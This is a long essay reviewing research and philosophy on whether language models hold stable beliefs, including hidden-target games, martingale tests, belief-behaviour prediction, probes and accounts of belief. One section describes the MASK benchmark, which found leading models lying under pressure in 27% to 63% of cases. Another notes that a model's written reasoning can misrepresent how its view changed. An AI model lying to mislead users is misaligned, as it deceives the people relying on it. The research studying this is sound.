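Praise from the user adds 1.0 to the mark when the paragraph is pasted in or appears in a fresh context, but only 0.4 when the model has just written it. With leading requests, the authorship effect is therefore only 0.4 (8.4 − 8.0), and a researcher who used only such requests would underestimate it. The model may tend not to give marks much above 8, or praise and authorship may raise the mark in overlapping ways.

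Each average needs enough marks. If repeated marks for one paragraph have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is 0.22 for an average of 20 marks and 0.32 for the difference between two such averages. The margin of error for that difference is about 0.6 points, so the authorship effect of 1.0 would be detectable but the context effect of 0.5 would not. With 100 marks each, the margin falls to about 0.3. To find out whether the result holds for other paragraphs, the researcher would also need to repeat the experiment with many paragraphs on different subjects.

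Even perfect data would leave more than one explanation for the difference in marks. Moving the paragraph into the assistant's turn makes the model its apparent author, but it also makes the paragraph a response to a request, so a low mark would imply that the model had served the user badly. When the user pastes the paragraph in, the model may still treat that as a sign that the user likes it. This would raise the 7.0 mark given in that condition and make the authorship effect look too small.

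The model might give its own text the extra 0.7 because it recognises its style, finds the wording easier to predict, or overlooks weaknesses that it also overlooked while writing. Matching the paragraphs' marks in a fresh context doesn't rule out these causes, because the effect of each could grow once the paragraph is in the assistant's turn. The context effect also combines two influences, since the conversation includes the paragraph's purpose and more text about buses.

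The experiment also can't show which mark is fairest. A researcher can test whether programs that received generous ratings work, but an argument about bus fares has no such test, so the paragraph might deserve the 8.0, the 6.5 or neither.

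## Testing for a stable position behind the answers

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the others try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The physicist John Archibald Wheeler described a variant in which nobody picks an object. Each answer only has to leave at least one object that fits everything said so far. The guesser hears consistent answers and may even win, although there was nothing to find at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares chat models to Wheeler's players.

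If a model defends free buses in five answers in a row, it may have a settled view, or it may just be making each answer fit the earlier ones in its context. Checking the answers for contradictions can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have to look at something the model hasn't yet said, or compare answers it gave without seeing the others.

### A model that picks a secret target

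In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play the answering side of the game. A model was given ten candidates, which were numbers from 0 to 99 or things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and had to choose one without saying which. A second model asked yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy which candidate the model had selected, and discarded the copy, so the main conversation never contained the target. Where they could, they set the answering model's temperature to 0 so that random sampling would not cause changes.

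The table shows how often the named target changed from one turn to the next and how many dialogues contained contradictory answers, both as percentages.

| Model | Target changed: numbers | Target changed: objects | Contradictory dialogues: numbers | Contradictory dialogues: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 | 43 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
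| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 | 81 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54 | 27 | 29 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71 | 33 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-4o never contradicted itself in either game, but the number it named changed on 43% of turns. A player reading only the main conversation would have had no reason to suspect this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number after every turn, which is more change than random picks would produce, since those would sometimes repeat. These models are now old. The percentages also suggest only about 20 to 40 dialogues per model and game, many of which shared their opening turns, so small differences mean little.

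A model can name a new target even when its preferences have barely changed. Luo and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the average divergence between turns in the object game was only 0.09. A shift from 60–40 to 40–60 between two candidates gives about the same figure and changes which one ranks first. DeepSeek may therefore have wavered between nearly equal options more than it chose one firmly and then switched.

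Training could reduce the drift, but it did not clearly create a stable target. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave the first time they asked for the target. Changes in the number game fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction. A model that always named the third candidate would get a perfect score for drift, even if its answers to the guesser contradicted that choice. A different training objective cut contradictory dialogues from 100% to 14% but left the drift almost as high as before.

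### Why there may be no target to remember

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) had already argued that a model playing this game never commits to an object. On that account, the model makes up an object only when it has to reveal one, and could have named another that fitted its answers equally well.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model whose only input is the conversation can't keep a secret properly. Suppose the answers so far fit both a panda and a polar bear, and the guesser asks whether the animal eats bamboo. The correct answer is yes if the player chose the panda and no if the player chose the polar bear. The model's input is the same in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability and can't reliably give the answer that fits the animal it "chose".

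The proof applies only if the choice could have been different after the same opening message. If a model's weights made it favour the panda whenever it saw this particular list, it could work out that preference again at every turn and answer accordingly, without having written anything down. Models do have such favourites. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports that Baldelli and colleagues found that the secrets models choose cluster strongly on a few options. But the drift in Luo and colleagues' games suggests that these preferences are too weak, or too easily disturbed by the questions, to replace a memory.

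A player with no secret can still give consistent answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated Bulls-and-Cows, in which the guesser looks for a number with five different digits and learns after each guess how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. There are 27,216 possible numbers. One simulated host fixed a number at the start. Another had no number. After each guess, it picked a number at random from those that fitted its earlier answers and answered as if that had been the secret. The games took 5.92 guesses on average with either host, so a guesser could not tell from the results which host had a number.

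Real assistants do much worse than that second host. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. Each time, it said that it had chosen a number, but it contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said that it had forgotten the number. In the simulation, a host that took account of the earlier answers on 80% of turns contradicted itself in 41% of games. Such a host would contradict itself in all five of five games only about 1% of the time, so ChatGPT probably kept track of its answers less reliably than that host.

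Baldelli and colleagues test whether a model has settled on a secret word by splitting a game of Hangman into several copies. In one copy, they ask the model for its word. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word that fits the letters so far. A player with a fixed word should say yes to that word and no to all the others. Ordinary chat models failed this test regardless of size, and so did models with memory systems that look up earlier text. Models became consistent when they kept private notes, which they updated each turn and the guesser could not see. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's summary, the success rate with notes reached 100% on Hangman, but one model succeeded only 16% to 20% of the time when it played a patient with a hidden illness. Hidden reasoning could serve the same purpose as notes if the system keeps it between turns and the model writes its choice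 there.

These games test whether a model remembers an arbitrary choice, but opinions needn't depend on that kind of memory. A player who forgets choosing a panda can't work the choice out again, because there was no reason to prefer it to a polar bear. A model that forgets what it said about free buses can still reconsider the lost revenue and the shorter boarding times, and may reach the same view because its weights make that view likely. Failing the hidden-target game therefore shows that consistent answers can occur without anything fixed behind them, but it doesn't show that a model lacks stable opinions.

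### When every option is correct

Most other tests of consistency use questions with a right answer, which makes it hard to separate skill from stability. A model that can add will answer 17 + 25 with 42 however long the conversation runs, while a model that guesses will give varying answers. The difference in their scores reflects skill at arithmetic more than any tendency to keep a position.

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) partly avoided this by giving OpenAI's models number sequences with several valid continuations. For example, 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. The models continued a sequence and, in a separate prompt, gave the formula behind it. More capable models matched their continuation to their formula much more often. But finding a formula also takes skill, so the improvement may not have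 been in consistency alone.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) designed multiple-choice questions on which any option the model picks is correct, so no model can score well just by knowing the answer. They test whether a model holds the same belief after its context grows as it did before. The design also lets them distinguish a failure to keep the belief from a mistake in reasoning or a bias towards certain options.

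Size alone did not make models more consistent on this measure. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but the models with that training also made more logical errors. Both can happen because keeping a belief and reasoning correctly from it can be separate abilities. A model could favour option B throughout and still draw a wrong conclusion from it, or write flawless steps while its preference moved from B to C. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that stable beliefs and consistency on the surface are not necessarily linked. A model's written reasoning may therefore be an unreliable record of how its view developed, since the text can look orderly while the view behind it changes.

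### Predictable changes of mind

A stable position should still change with new evidence, but the direction of the change should not be predictable. Someone who knows they will be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities one might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

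Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and then samples an answer, which will be A six times out of ten. The two lines below show the average probability of A after that answer for a coherent model and for one that drifts:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72

In the first line, the model's probability rises to 0.70 if it answers A and falls to 0.45 if it doesn't, and the average stays at 0.60. In the second, the probability rises by 0.12 on average, although the model has received no new information about the question.

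In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B by having it answer the same common-sense question repeatedly in one context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the same model removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own certainty, because a confident model repeats itself and an uncertain one produces a mixture. They acknowledge that settled averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

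A model could satisfy the martingale property exactly and still have no position on the question. Suppose it picks A with probability 0.6 the first time and then always repeats its first answer. Its later probability of A is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, so the average is still 0.6 and the model passes. The martingale test can reveal an unstable position, but it can't distinguish a stable position from a tendency to copy a visible answer.

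Beliefs can also drift while a model reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models think at length about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the text and estimated the belief expressed at the start and at the end. The researchers then fitted a line through the results:

change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant

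If updates are unpredictable, *M* is 0. If *M* is 0.2, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average gain 0.1 more than one that starts at 0.3. *M* was positive across many models, subjects and prompts, so reasoning tended to push models further in the direction they already leaned. Higher values of *M* were also associated with less accurate forecasts.

Random errors in the estimated beliefs can't explain a positive score. If the first estimate is too high by chance, the second will tend to be lower, which makes *M* negative. A systematic error is a more plausible explanation, because the judging model may treat a long argument for one side as a sign of greater confidence. The link with poor forecasts suggests that the drift is at least partly real.

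### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model has a stable degree of belief, the same number should explain its answers to differently worded questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three settings. The models included small Gemma models, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra).

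| Setting | What the model reads | What it has to judge | The basic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | Details of a patient from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to test the patient |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game so far, as one player sees it | Whether another player is the werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Two versions of a survey experiment | Which version will give the higher average result | Which version to prioritise in a follow-up |

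For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these was the basic decision in the table, and the other 12 specified when to act, using a probability threshold, penalties for the two possible mistakes or a bet. A bet that wins *r* points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability is above 1 / (*r* + 1). For example, at odds of two to one, a model should accept when its probability is above a third. Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that all three kinds of instruction called for the same decisions.

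They then assumed that each case has a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which represents the model's degree of belief. The stated probability should scatter around *z*. For each decision, they fitted the formula

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* × ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where *P* is the probability that the model acts. The constant *β* has to be positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely. Together, *α* and *β* determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. With an *α* of 2.8 and a *β* of 4, for instance, the switch comes at a belief of about 0.33. The model would order a test for 94% of patients with a *z* of 0.5 and for 6% of those with a *z* of 0.2.

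Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and used it to predict the model's answers on others. They estimated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the concordance index, a general form of the AUROC, was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

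A harder version of the test used the formula to predict decisions whose type and setting were both absent from the fitting data. For example, someone could fit the formula to thresholds and costs in kidney disease and social science, then predict bets in Werewolf. For the best models, these predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.

Asking a model "How likely is it?" was a good way to measure *z*. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the above-chance accuracy that all the other answers gave together. Earlier studies had found that models' stated probabilities did not match their actions, and weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's data often showed this kind of mismatch. For example, many needed a higher probability to act when the decision took the form of a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the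 thresholds in its instructions, whatever form they took.

A model's stated probabilities can rank cases well and still leave out information that the model uses in its decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) sets out conditions under which stated probabilities can't be the real beliefs of any rational agent. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% risk but orders tests for only half of them, and that half has the disease more often. The model must have used a sign of disease that the 30% didn't reflect. Smolin and Wilder tested for a similar link between decisions and outcomes that the stated probabilities didn't explain, and found that it was usually small in capable models.

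Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models in these settings. The evidence for this is good, particularly because a model could not copy its answer from one prompt to another. But the high scores depend partly on how much the cases differ. If half of the patients are obviously ill and the others obviously well, even a crude impression of each will predict most decisions. Smolin and Wilder also excluded any case in which a model gave an unusable answer to one of the prompts. This removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases but almost none of the GPT models', so the gap between strong and weak models may be wider than reported.

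A simple formula would also pass the test. Suppose a program calculates a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, reports it, and recommends a scan when the risk is above some threshold. Both the report and the recommendation could be predicted perfectly from the risk alone. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Better predictions won't settle that dispute, because it is about what counts as a belief.

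Their last experiment tested whether the position belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases five times, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning was in the model's context. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece. So part of the position seems to come from the weights and carry over between conversations, while part forms as the model reasons. The balance may differ in the strongest models in the study, which this experiment didn't include.

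### When consistent answers count as a belief

Some tests depend on a yes-or-no verdict on what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie, meaning that they say something they believe to be false in order to mislead. It compares what a model says under pressure, such as when writing a press statement for a company with something to hide, with what it says when asked about the same fact in a neutral prompt. The comparison is needed because a model that gives a wrong answer may just be mistaken.

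Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, if that answer agrees with its replies to related questions. They ask the neutral question three times. If the fact has only two possible values, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, they add two indirect questions. If a model's answers conflict, it has "no belief" about that fact, and whatever it says under pressure doesn't count as a lie. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

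The check is strict about uncertain views. If a model chose each answer by tossing a coin, all five would agree only 1 time in 16. But a model that gave the same answer 80% of the time would still pass only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33). Under Smolin and Wilder's method, such a model would count as having a moderately strong belief, whereas MASK would usually record none.

Larger models passed the check more often, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that models have beliefs. The result may just reflect knowledge, since larger models know more facts, and a model that knows the poverty rate will report it consistently. Tsujimura and colleagues designed their questions to remove the influence of knowledge, and size alone then made no difference.

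MASK also assumes that the model's belief survives the pressure. A prompt that presented new evidence might change the model's mind, making its false statement sincere, so Ren and colleagues left out such prompts. As a further check, they followed GPT-4o's statements with a question that took it out of its role and let it admit to lying. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. The correct answer was therefore still available after the pressure had gone, but GPT-4o could have worked it out afresh at that point. Tang and colleagues found correct positions in models' reasoning while the models were conceding, which is more direct evidence that the belief survives.

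*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions to test how far a false claim affects a model's other answers. After making the claim, the model gets a question that it should answer differently depending on whether it believes the claim or is only stating it. For example, a model that has said the Earth is flat might have to plan the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it plans a route over a globe, the claim has not affected its reasoning about travel. A route over a flat map is harder to interpret, because a model that plays its role well would give the same answer as one that believed the claim.

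## What consistency can show about belief

A model writes that free buses speed up boarding. A dozen messages later, the user asks whether that is true, and the model says it is. Many users would conclude that the model believes it. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The model's later judgement fits its earlier statement.
2. The best explanation is a lasting state in the model that represents the claim as true.
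3. A lasting state of that kind is a belief.

People reason the same way when they infer from droppings in the kitchen that there is a mouse. The more plausible the other explanations are, the weaker the inference, and several other explanations for a model's consistency are plausible.

### Do the two answers fit?

The first premise is true of some models on some subjects. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, recent models usually accepted their own examples of a concept but often missed the gaps they had deliberately left in their explanations.

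Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, no language model's sentences mean anything, so nothing a model writes later can agree or disagree with what it wrote before.

A researcher can repair the argument by reading both texts as any English speaker would and asking why the model produces texts that fit together when read that way. The objection is stronger against the claim that the answers *express* a belief, since expressing something seems to require meaning it.

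### Other explanations of the fit

A model can agree with its earlier answer by copying it, without holding a lasting belief. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma did more than copy, at least on easy questions, but making the answer visible clearly produced agreement that would not otherwise have occurred. Training can also produce agreement, as when Li and colleagues' model came to agree with itself more while its arithmetic got worse.

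Lying causes a different problem. A company spokesman who knows that a drug is dangerous can call it safe in every interview, and his answers will all be consistent. He does have a lasting state that represents something as true, namely that the drug is dangerous. His consistency is therefore decent evidence that he has beliefs about the drug, but bad evidence of what they are.

It is also unclear what "lasting" means for a language model. The weights stay the same between conversations, so any tendency stored in them lasts. Within a conversation, a model can also use its stored calculations for earlier words, which hold much more information than the words themselves. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can use 64,000 separate signals from the first 100 tokens, each consisting of 128 numbers.

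They also tested whether these stored calculations affect how a model later describes itself. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had gradually begun to call itself conscious. They then shifted the stored calculations for the assistant's earlier words by about 15% towards ordinary assistant behaviour, without changing the words. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version called itself a "language model" every time.

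This gives the second premise some support, because a state other than the visible words carried the earlier self-description forward. But the model computed that state from the words, and would compute much the same state again from the same transcript. So within a conversation, the state lasts as long as the text does, and editing the text changes it.

According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model can also represent a piece of information as factual at the beginning of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the other way round. Replaying a script that another model had written produced similar changes. A model could therefore agree with its last few messages at every point without representing the same things as true throughout, because its representations had changed along with the messages.

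In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish stationary traits, which stay the same over an interaction, from reflective traits, which mirror the model's earlier behaviour. They found that truthfulness was stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. A model with either kind of truthfulness will look consistent if its first answers were true. Researchers can tell the two apart by planting false answers at the start, because a model with reflective truthfulness will tend to keep giving false ones.

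### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about the third premise because they disagree about what a belief is.

On a dispositional account, believing that free buses speed up boarding means being disposed to behave and think in certain ways. A believer will say so when asked, expect shorter stops, and be surprised by a slow queue at a free bus. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who defends this kind of account, has adapted it to language models. In the version Ward and colleagues quote, the behavioural part requires a model to consistently assert the claim, or something in keeping with it, when asked directly. He calls the adapted version "belief*" because it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences.

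Consistency matters most on this account because it is part of what having a belief is. Nobody has to infer a hidden state, so the second premise is unnecessary. But people normally expect much more of a believer than a disposition to say yes. Ward and colleagues went further by asking models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model counted as coherent if it accepted the third claim after accepting the other two. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score, a weakness shared by many tests of agreement.

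Dispositions are also hard to interpret without knowing what the believer wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that many dispositionalists think we can't specify how a believer will behave without also mentioning desires. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Similarly, a model that keeps praising free buses might think well of them and want to inform the user, or think badly of them and want to please a user who likes them.

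According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it has them, and that it is rational, gives good enough predictions of what it does. This summary is by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, and Smolin and Wilder quote it. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. Donald Davidson stressed that an interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together, because otherwise the interpreter could never work out what any of them were.

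*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains why this doesn't mean that everything has beliefs. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts far more. But explaining why a person buys a coffee in terms of their cells would be far too complicated, while a desire for coffee and a belief about where to get it explain the purchase well.

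By this standard, a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence of belief if a simpler hypothesis predicts it. Here the simpler hypotheses are that the model repeats the last answer in its context and that it tends to say yes. The belief hypothesis has to predict something they don't. Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the best evidence of this kind, because a single number predicted capable models' decisions across separate prompts, where there was nothing to copy. An interpretationist can reasonably conclude that those models have beliefs about kidney patients, but a dozen consistent remarks about buses in one chat would not justify concluding that a model has beliefs about buses.

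According to David Chalmers, most philosophers don't think that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he proposes the term "quasi-belief" for whatever a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something. Researchers can use quasi-beliefs to predict and compare models without settling whether they are real beliefs. The third premise is easy to accept if it is only about quasi-belief, but the conclusion is then weaker.

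Representational accounts require more than suitable behaviour. The system must also represent the claim about buses in a state that functions as a belief. Representing the claim isn't enough, because a mind can take different attitudes to the same claim. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers gives the example of a person who might believe that it is hot outside, want it to be, or give it a probability of 0.5. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein concluded that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have robust dispositions to act, which they considered necessary for beliefs and desires.

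### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a model's internal state as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small separate program they train to read some property, such as truth, from the model's internal calculations.

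In the latitude experiment, a model might say that Ban Pa Sak lies at 25.3 degrees north, which is wrong, and endorse this answer when it sees it again. Hanoi lies at about 21 degrees north, so a model that really believed the answer would place Ban Pa Sak north of Hanoi.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth on matters the model should know | The probe reads "Hanoi is in Vietnam" as true and "Hanoi is in France" as false |
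| Coherence | The state respects logic and survives rewording | If the probe reads "Ban Pa Sak is north of Hanoi" as true, it reads "Hanoi is south of Ban Pa Sak" as true and "Ban Pa Sak is not north of Hanoi" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | The same probe also works for sums and for facts about birds |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | After researchers change the state from true to false, the model stops sending travellers north from Hanoi |

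Endorsing the answer establishes none of this. Seeing its earlier answer made Gemma more likely to give the same letter, and a probe could show whether its representation of the town's location also changed. If the representation stayed the same, it would be a mistake to call this a stronger belief. If the probe's reading changed and the model's travel directions changed with it, a belief-like state became stronger for no good reason.

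Herrmann and Levinstein show why one criterion alone is not enough. Earlier researchers had trained probes for accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too easy to satisfy, because properties other than truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, can follow much the same logic.

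Uniformity is doubtful in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that models represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about cities. Use is the hardest criterion to test because a belief's effect on what a model writes depends on the model's goal, and lying requires accurate beliefs as much as honest speech does.

None of the four criteria requires the state to last. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but leave open whether to require it, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality makes any demands across time. But a model judges an answer some time after writing it. It could meet all four criteria when it writes that Ban Pa Sak is at 25.3 degrees, and meet them all again five messages later while representing that claim as false.

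Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models because they thought that models' behaviour revealed too little. They pointed out that a person will bet real money on a belief, whereas a model can't be paid and may not care about money. That was a fair worry in 2024, but Smolin and Wilder have since found that capable models respond to imaginary bets much as they respond to other instructions with the same implications. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs from internal states are too fragile to rely on and need grounding in behaviour, and the failure with "not" supports their argument.

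### Should a model be consistent?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a state could meet the four criteria and still not be a belief, because what distinguishes a belief is that it is *supposed* to be true. Nothing is wrong with imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, but something has gone wrong if you believe it.

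A base model's internal states are supposed to help it predict text. If a false picture of the world predicted the text better, a model that used it would be working as intended. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world in detail. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, which gives the states a new purpose. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for its truth might do the same.

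The same reasoning bears on whether a model ought to be consistent. A person with contradictory beliefs can be irrational, but a toaster can't, because no standard of rationality applies to it. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs are a sure sign of error. A base model, however, learns from text full of contradictions, and reproducing them is part of its task. On this account, only a model trained to be truthful ought to be consistent.

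Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to another sceptical argument challenges this distinction. Shanahan argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that the goal of a process doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selects for offspring, yet humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a useful by-product is not the same as a purpose. They would then need to explain how human beliefs acquired truth as their purpose and why a base model's states could not acquire it in the same way.

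Post-training also rewards truth less directly than their argument requires. They acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Sharma and colleagues found that raters also reward answers that match the user's views. It is therefore unclear whether a state shaped by such training is supposed to be true, to please the user, or both.

Hofweber and colleagues go on to define how strongly a model believes something. They ask it whether a claim is true and compare the probability of all the ways of saying yes, *A*, with the probability of all the ways of saying no, *D*:

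credence = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The definition doesn't guarantee that the credences in a claim and its opposite add up to 1. A truth-seeking model whose credences don't is making a mistake, and an argument by the philosopher James Joyce shows why. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Ban Pa Sak is north of Hanoi and 0.6 that it isn't. One way to measure its error is to square the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and add the results. If the town is north of Hanoi, the error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If it isn't, the error is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have errors of about 0.41 and 0.61. This second pair is closer to the truth in both cases, so the model has no reason to keep the first.

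An inconsistent model may still be doing part of what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues point out that today's chat models are trained first on contradictory text and then with rewards for truthfulness. When such a model contradicts itself, an observer can't easily tell whether it is being irrational or correctly reproducing its training text. In related work with artificial training data, they found that a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the data were.

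They also argue that no standard yet governs how models should change their beliefs over time, because it's unclear what counts as evidence for a model. If so, a model that praises free buses and later criticises them breaks no rule about revising beliefs. That seems too lenient, because when Kumaran and colleagues listed the latitudes of invented cities in the prompt, the list was surely evidence about those cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may update its beliefs in this way within a conversation.

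Inconsistency does not show that beliefs are absent. Someone who says in the morning that a shop closes at six and in the afternoon that it closes at five still has beliefs about the shop. Only someone with beliefs can be irrational. Smolin and Wilder note that people also answer differently when a question is framed differently, and nobody concludes from this that people believe nothing. Davidson's point limits this argument. If the answers about the shop changed every time, with no pattern, no one could say what the speaker believed.

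### Credences that the methods might miss

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who report a model's confidence are usually making a literal claim about a mental state. They think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. A model that can find its way through a simulated building might have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes don't settle whether models have degrees of confidence, because a state that correlates with truth could in principle be a desire.

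Keeling and Street's more troubling claim is that models could have credences that the usual methods fail to measure. One of those methods, asking a question many times and counting the answers, is a test of consistency. If a model says yes 95 times out of 100, researchers may credit it with 95% confidence. But the count depends on settings that the user controls. At a temperature close to zero, a model that is only slightly more likely to say yes than no will say yes every time, so the count will hide its uncertainty. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and leaving every possible word available. Even then, they see no established reason for the count to match the credence. In people it often doesn't. Someone who is 70% sure that a shop is open will probably say yes whenever asked, not seven times out of ten.

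Asking a model to state its confidence has a similar weakness, because sampling picks one of several numbers it could have given. Reading the model's output probabilities avoids the sampling, but those are probabilities of words, whereas a credence is confidence in a claim. Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula as Hofweber and colleagues and reject it. If a model is asked whether Ban Pa Sak is north of Hanoi and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.1, "probably" 0.3 and irrelevant words the rest, the formula divides 0.5 by 0.6, the total for "yes" and "no". The result is 0.83, which leaves out "probably" altogether.

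Hofweber and colleagues leave out such hedges on purpose. They want to check whether a model that says "I'm certain" has a high credence, and they couldn't do that if the phrase helped define the credence. Keeling and Street object that "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does, and that no obvious rule combines the two into one number. Rewording the question can also change the result, and the formula doesn't determine which wording is right.

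Smolin and Wilder's results partly address this worry. The best models' stated probabilities predicted their other answers well, which would be unlikely if stated confidence tracked nothing. But Keeling and Street are concerned with credences that are real mental causes of behaviour, and a number can predict behaviour without helping to cause it.

### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

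The contradictions in a model's training text need not come from muddled writers. Imagine three authors who rank tennis players by height, each without contradicting themselves:

- The first puts Ana above Bea and Bea above Cleo.
- The second puts Bea above Cleo and Cleo above Ana.
- The third puts Cleo above Ana and Ana above Bea.

Two of the three say Ana is taller than Bea, two say Bea is taller than Cleo, and two say Cleo is taller than Ana. Someone who followed the majority on each question would get a circular ranking. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

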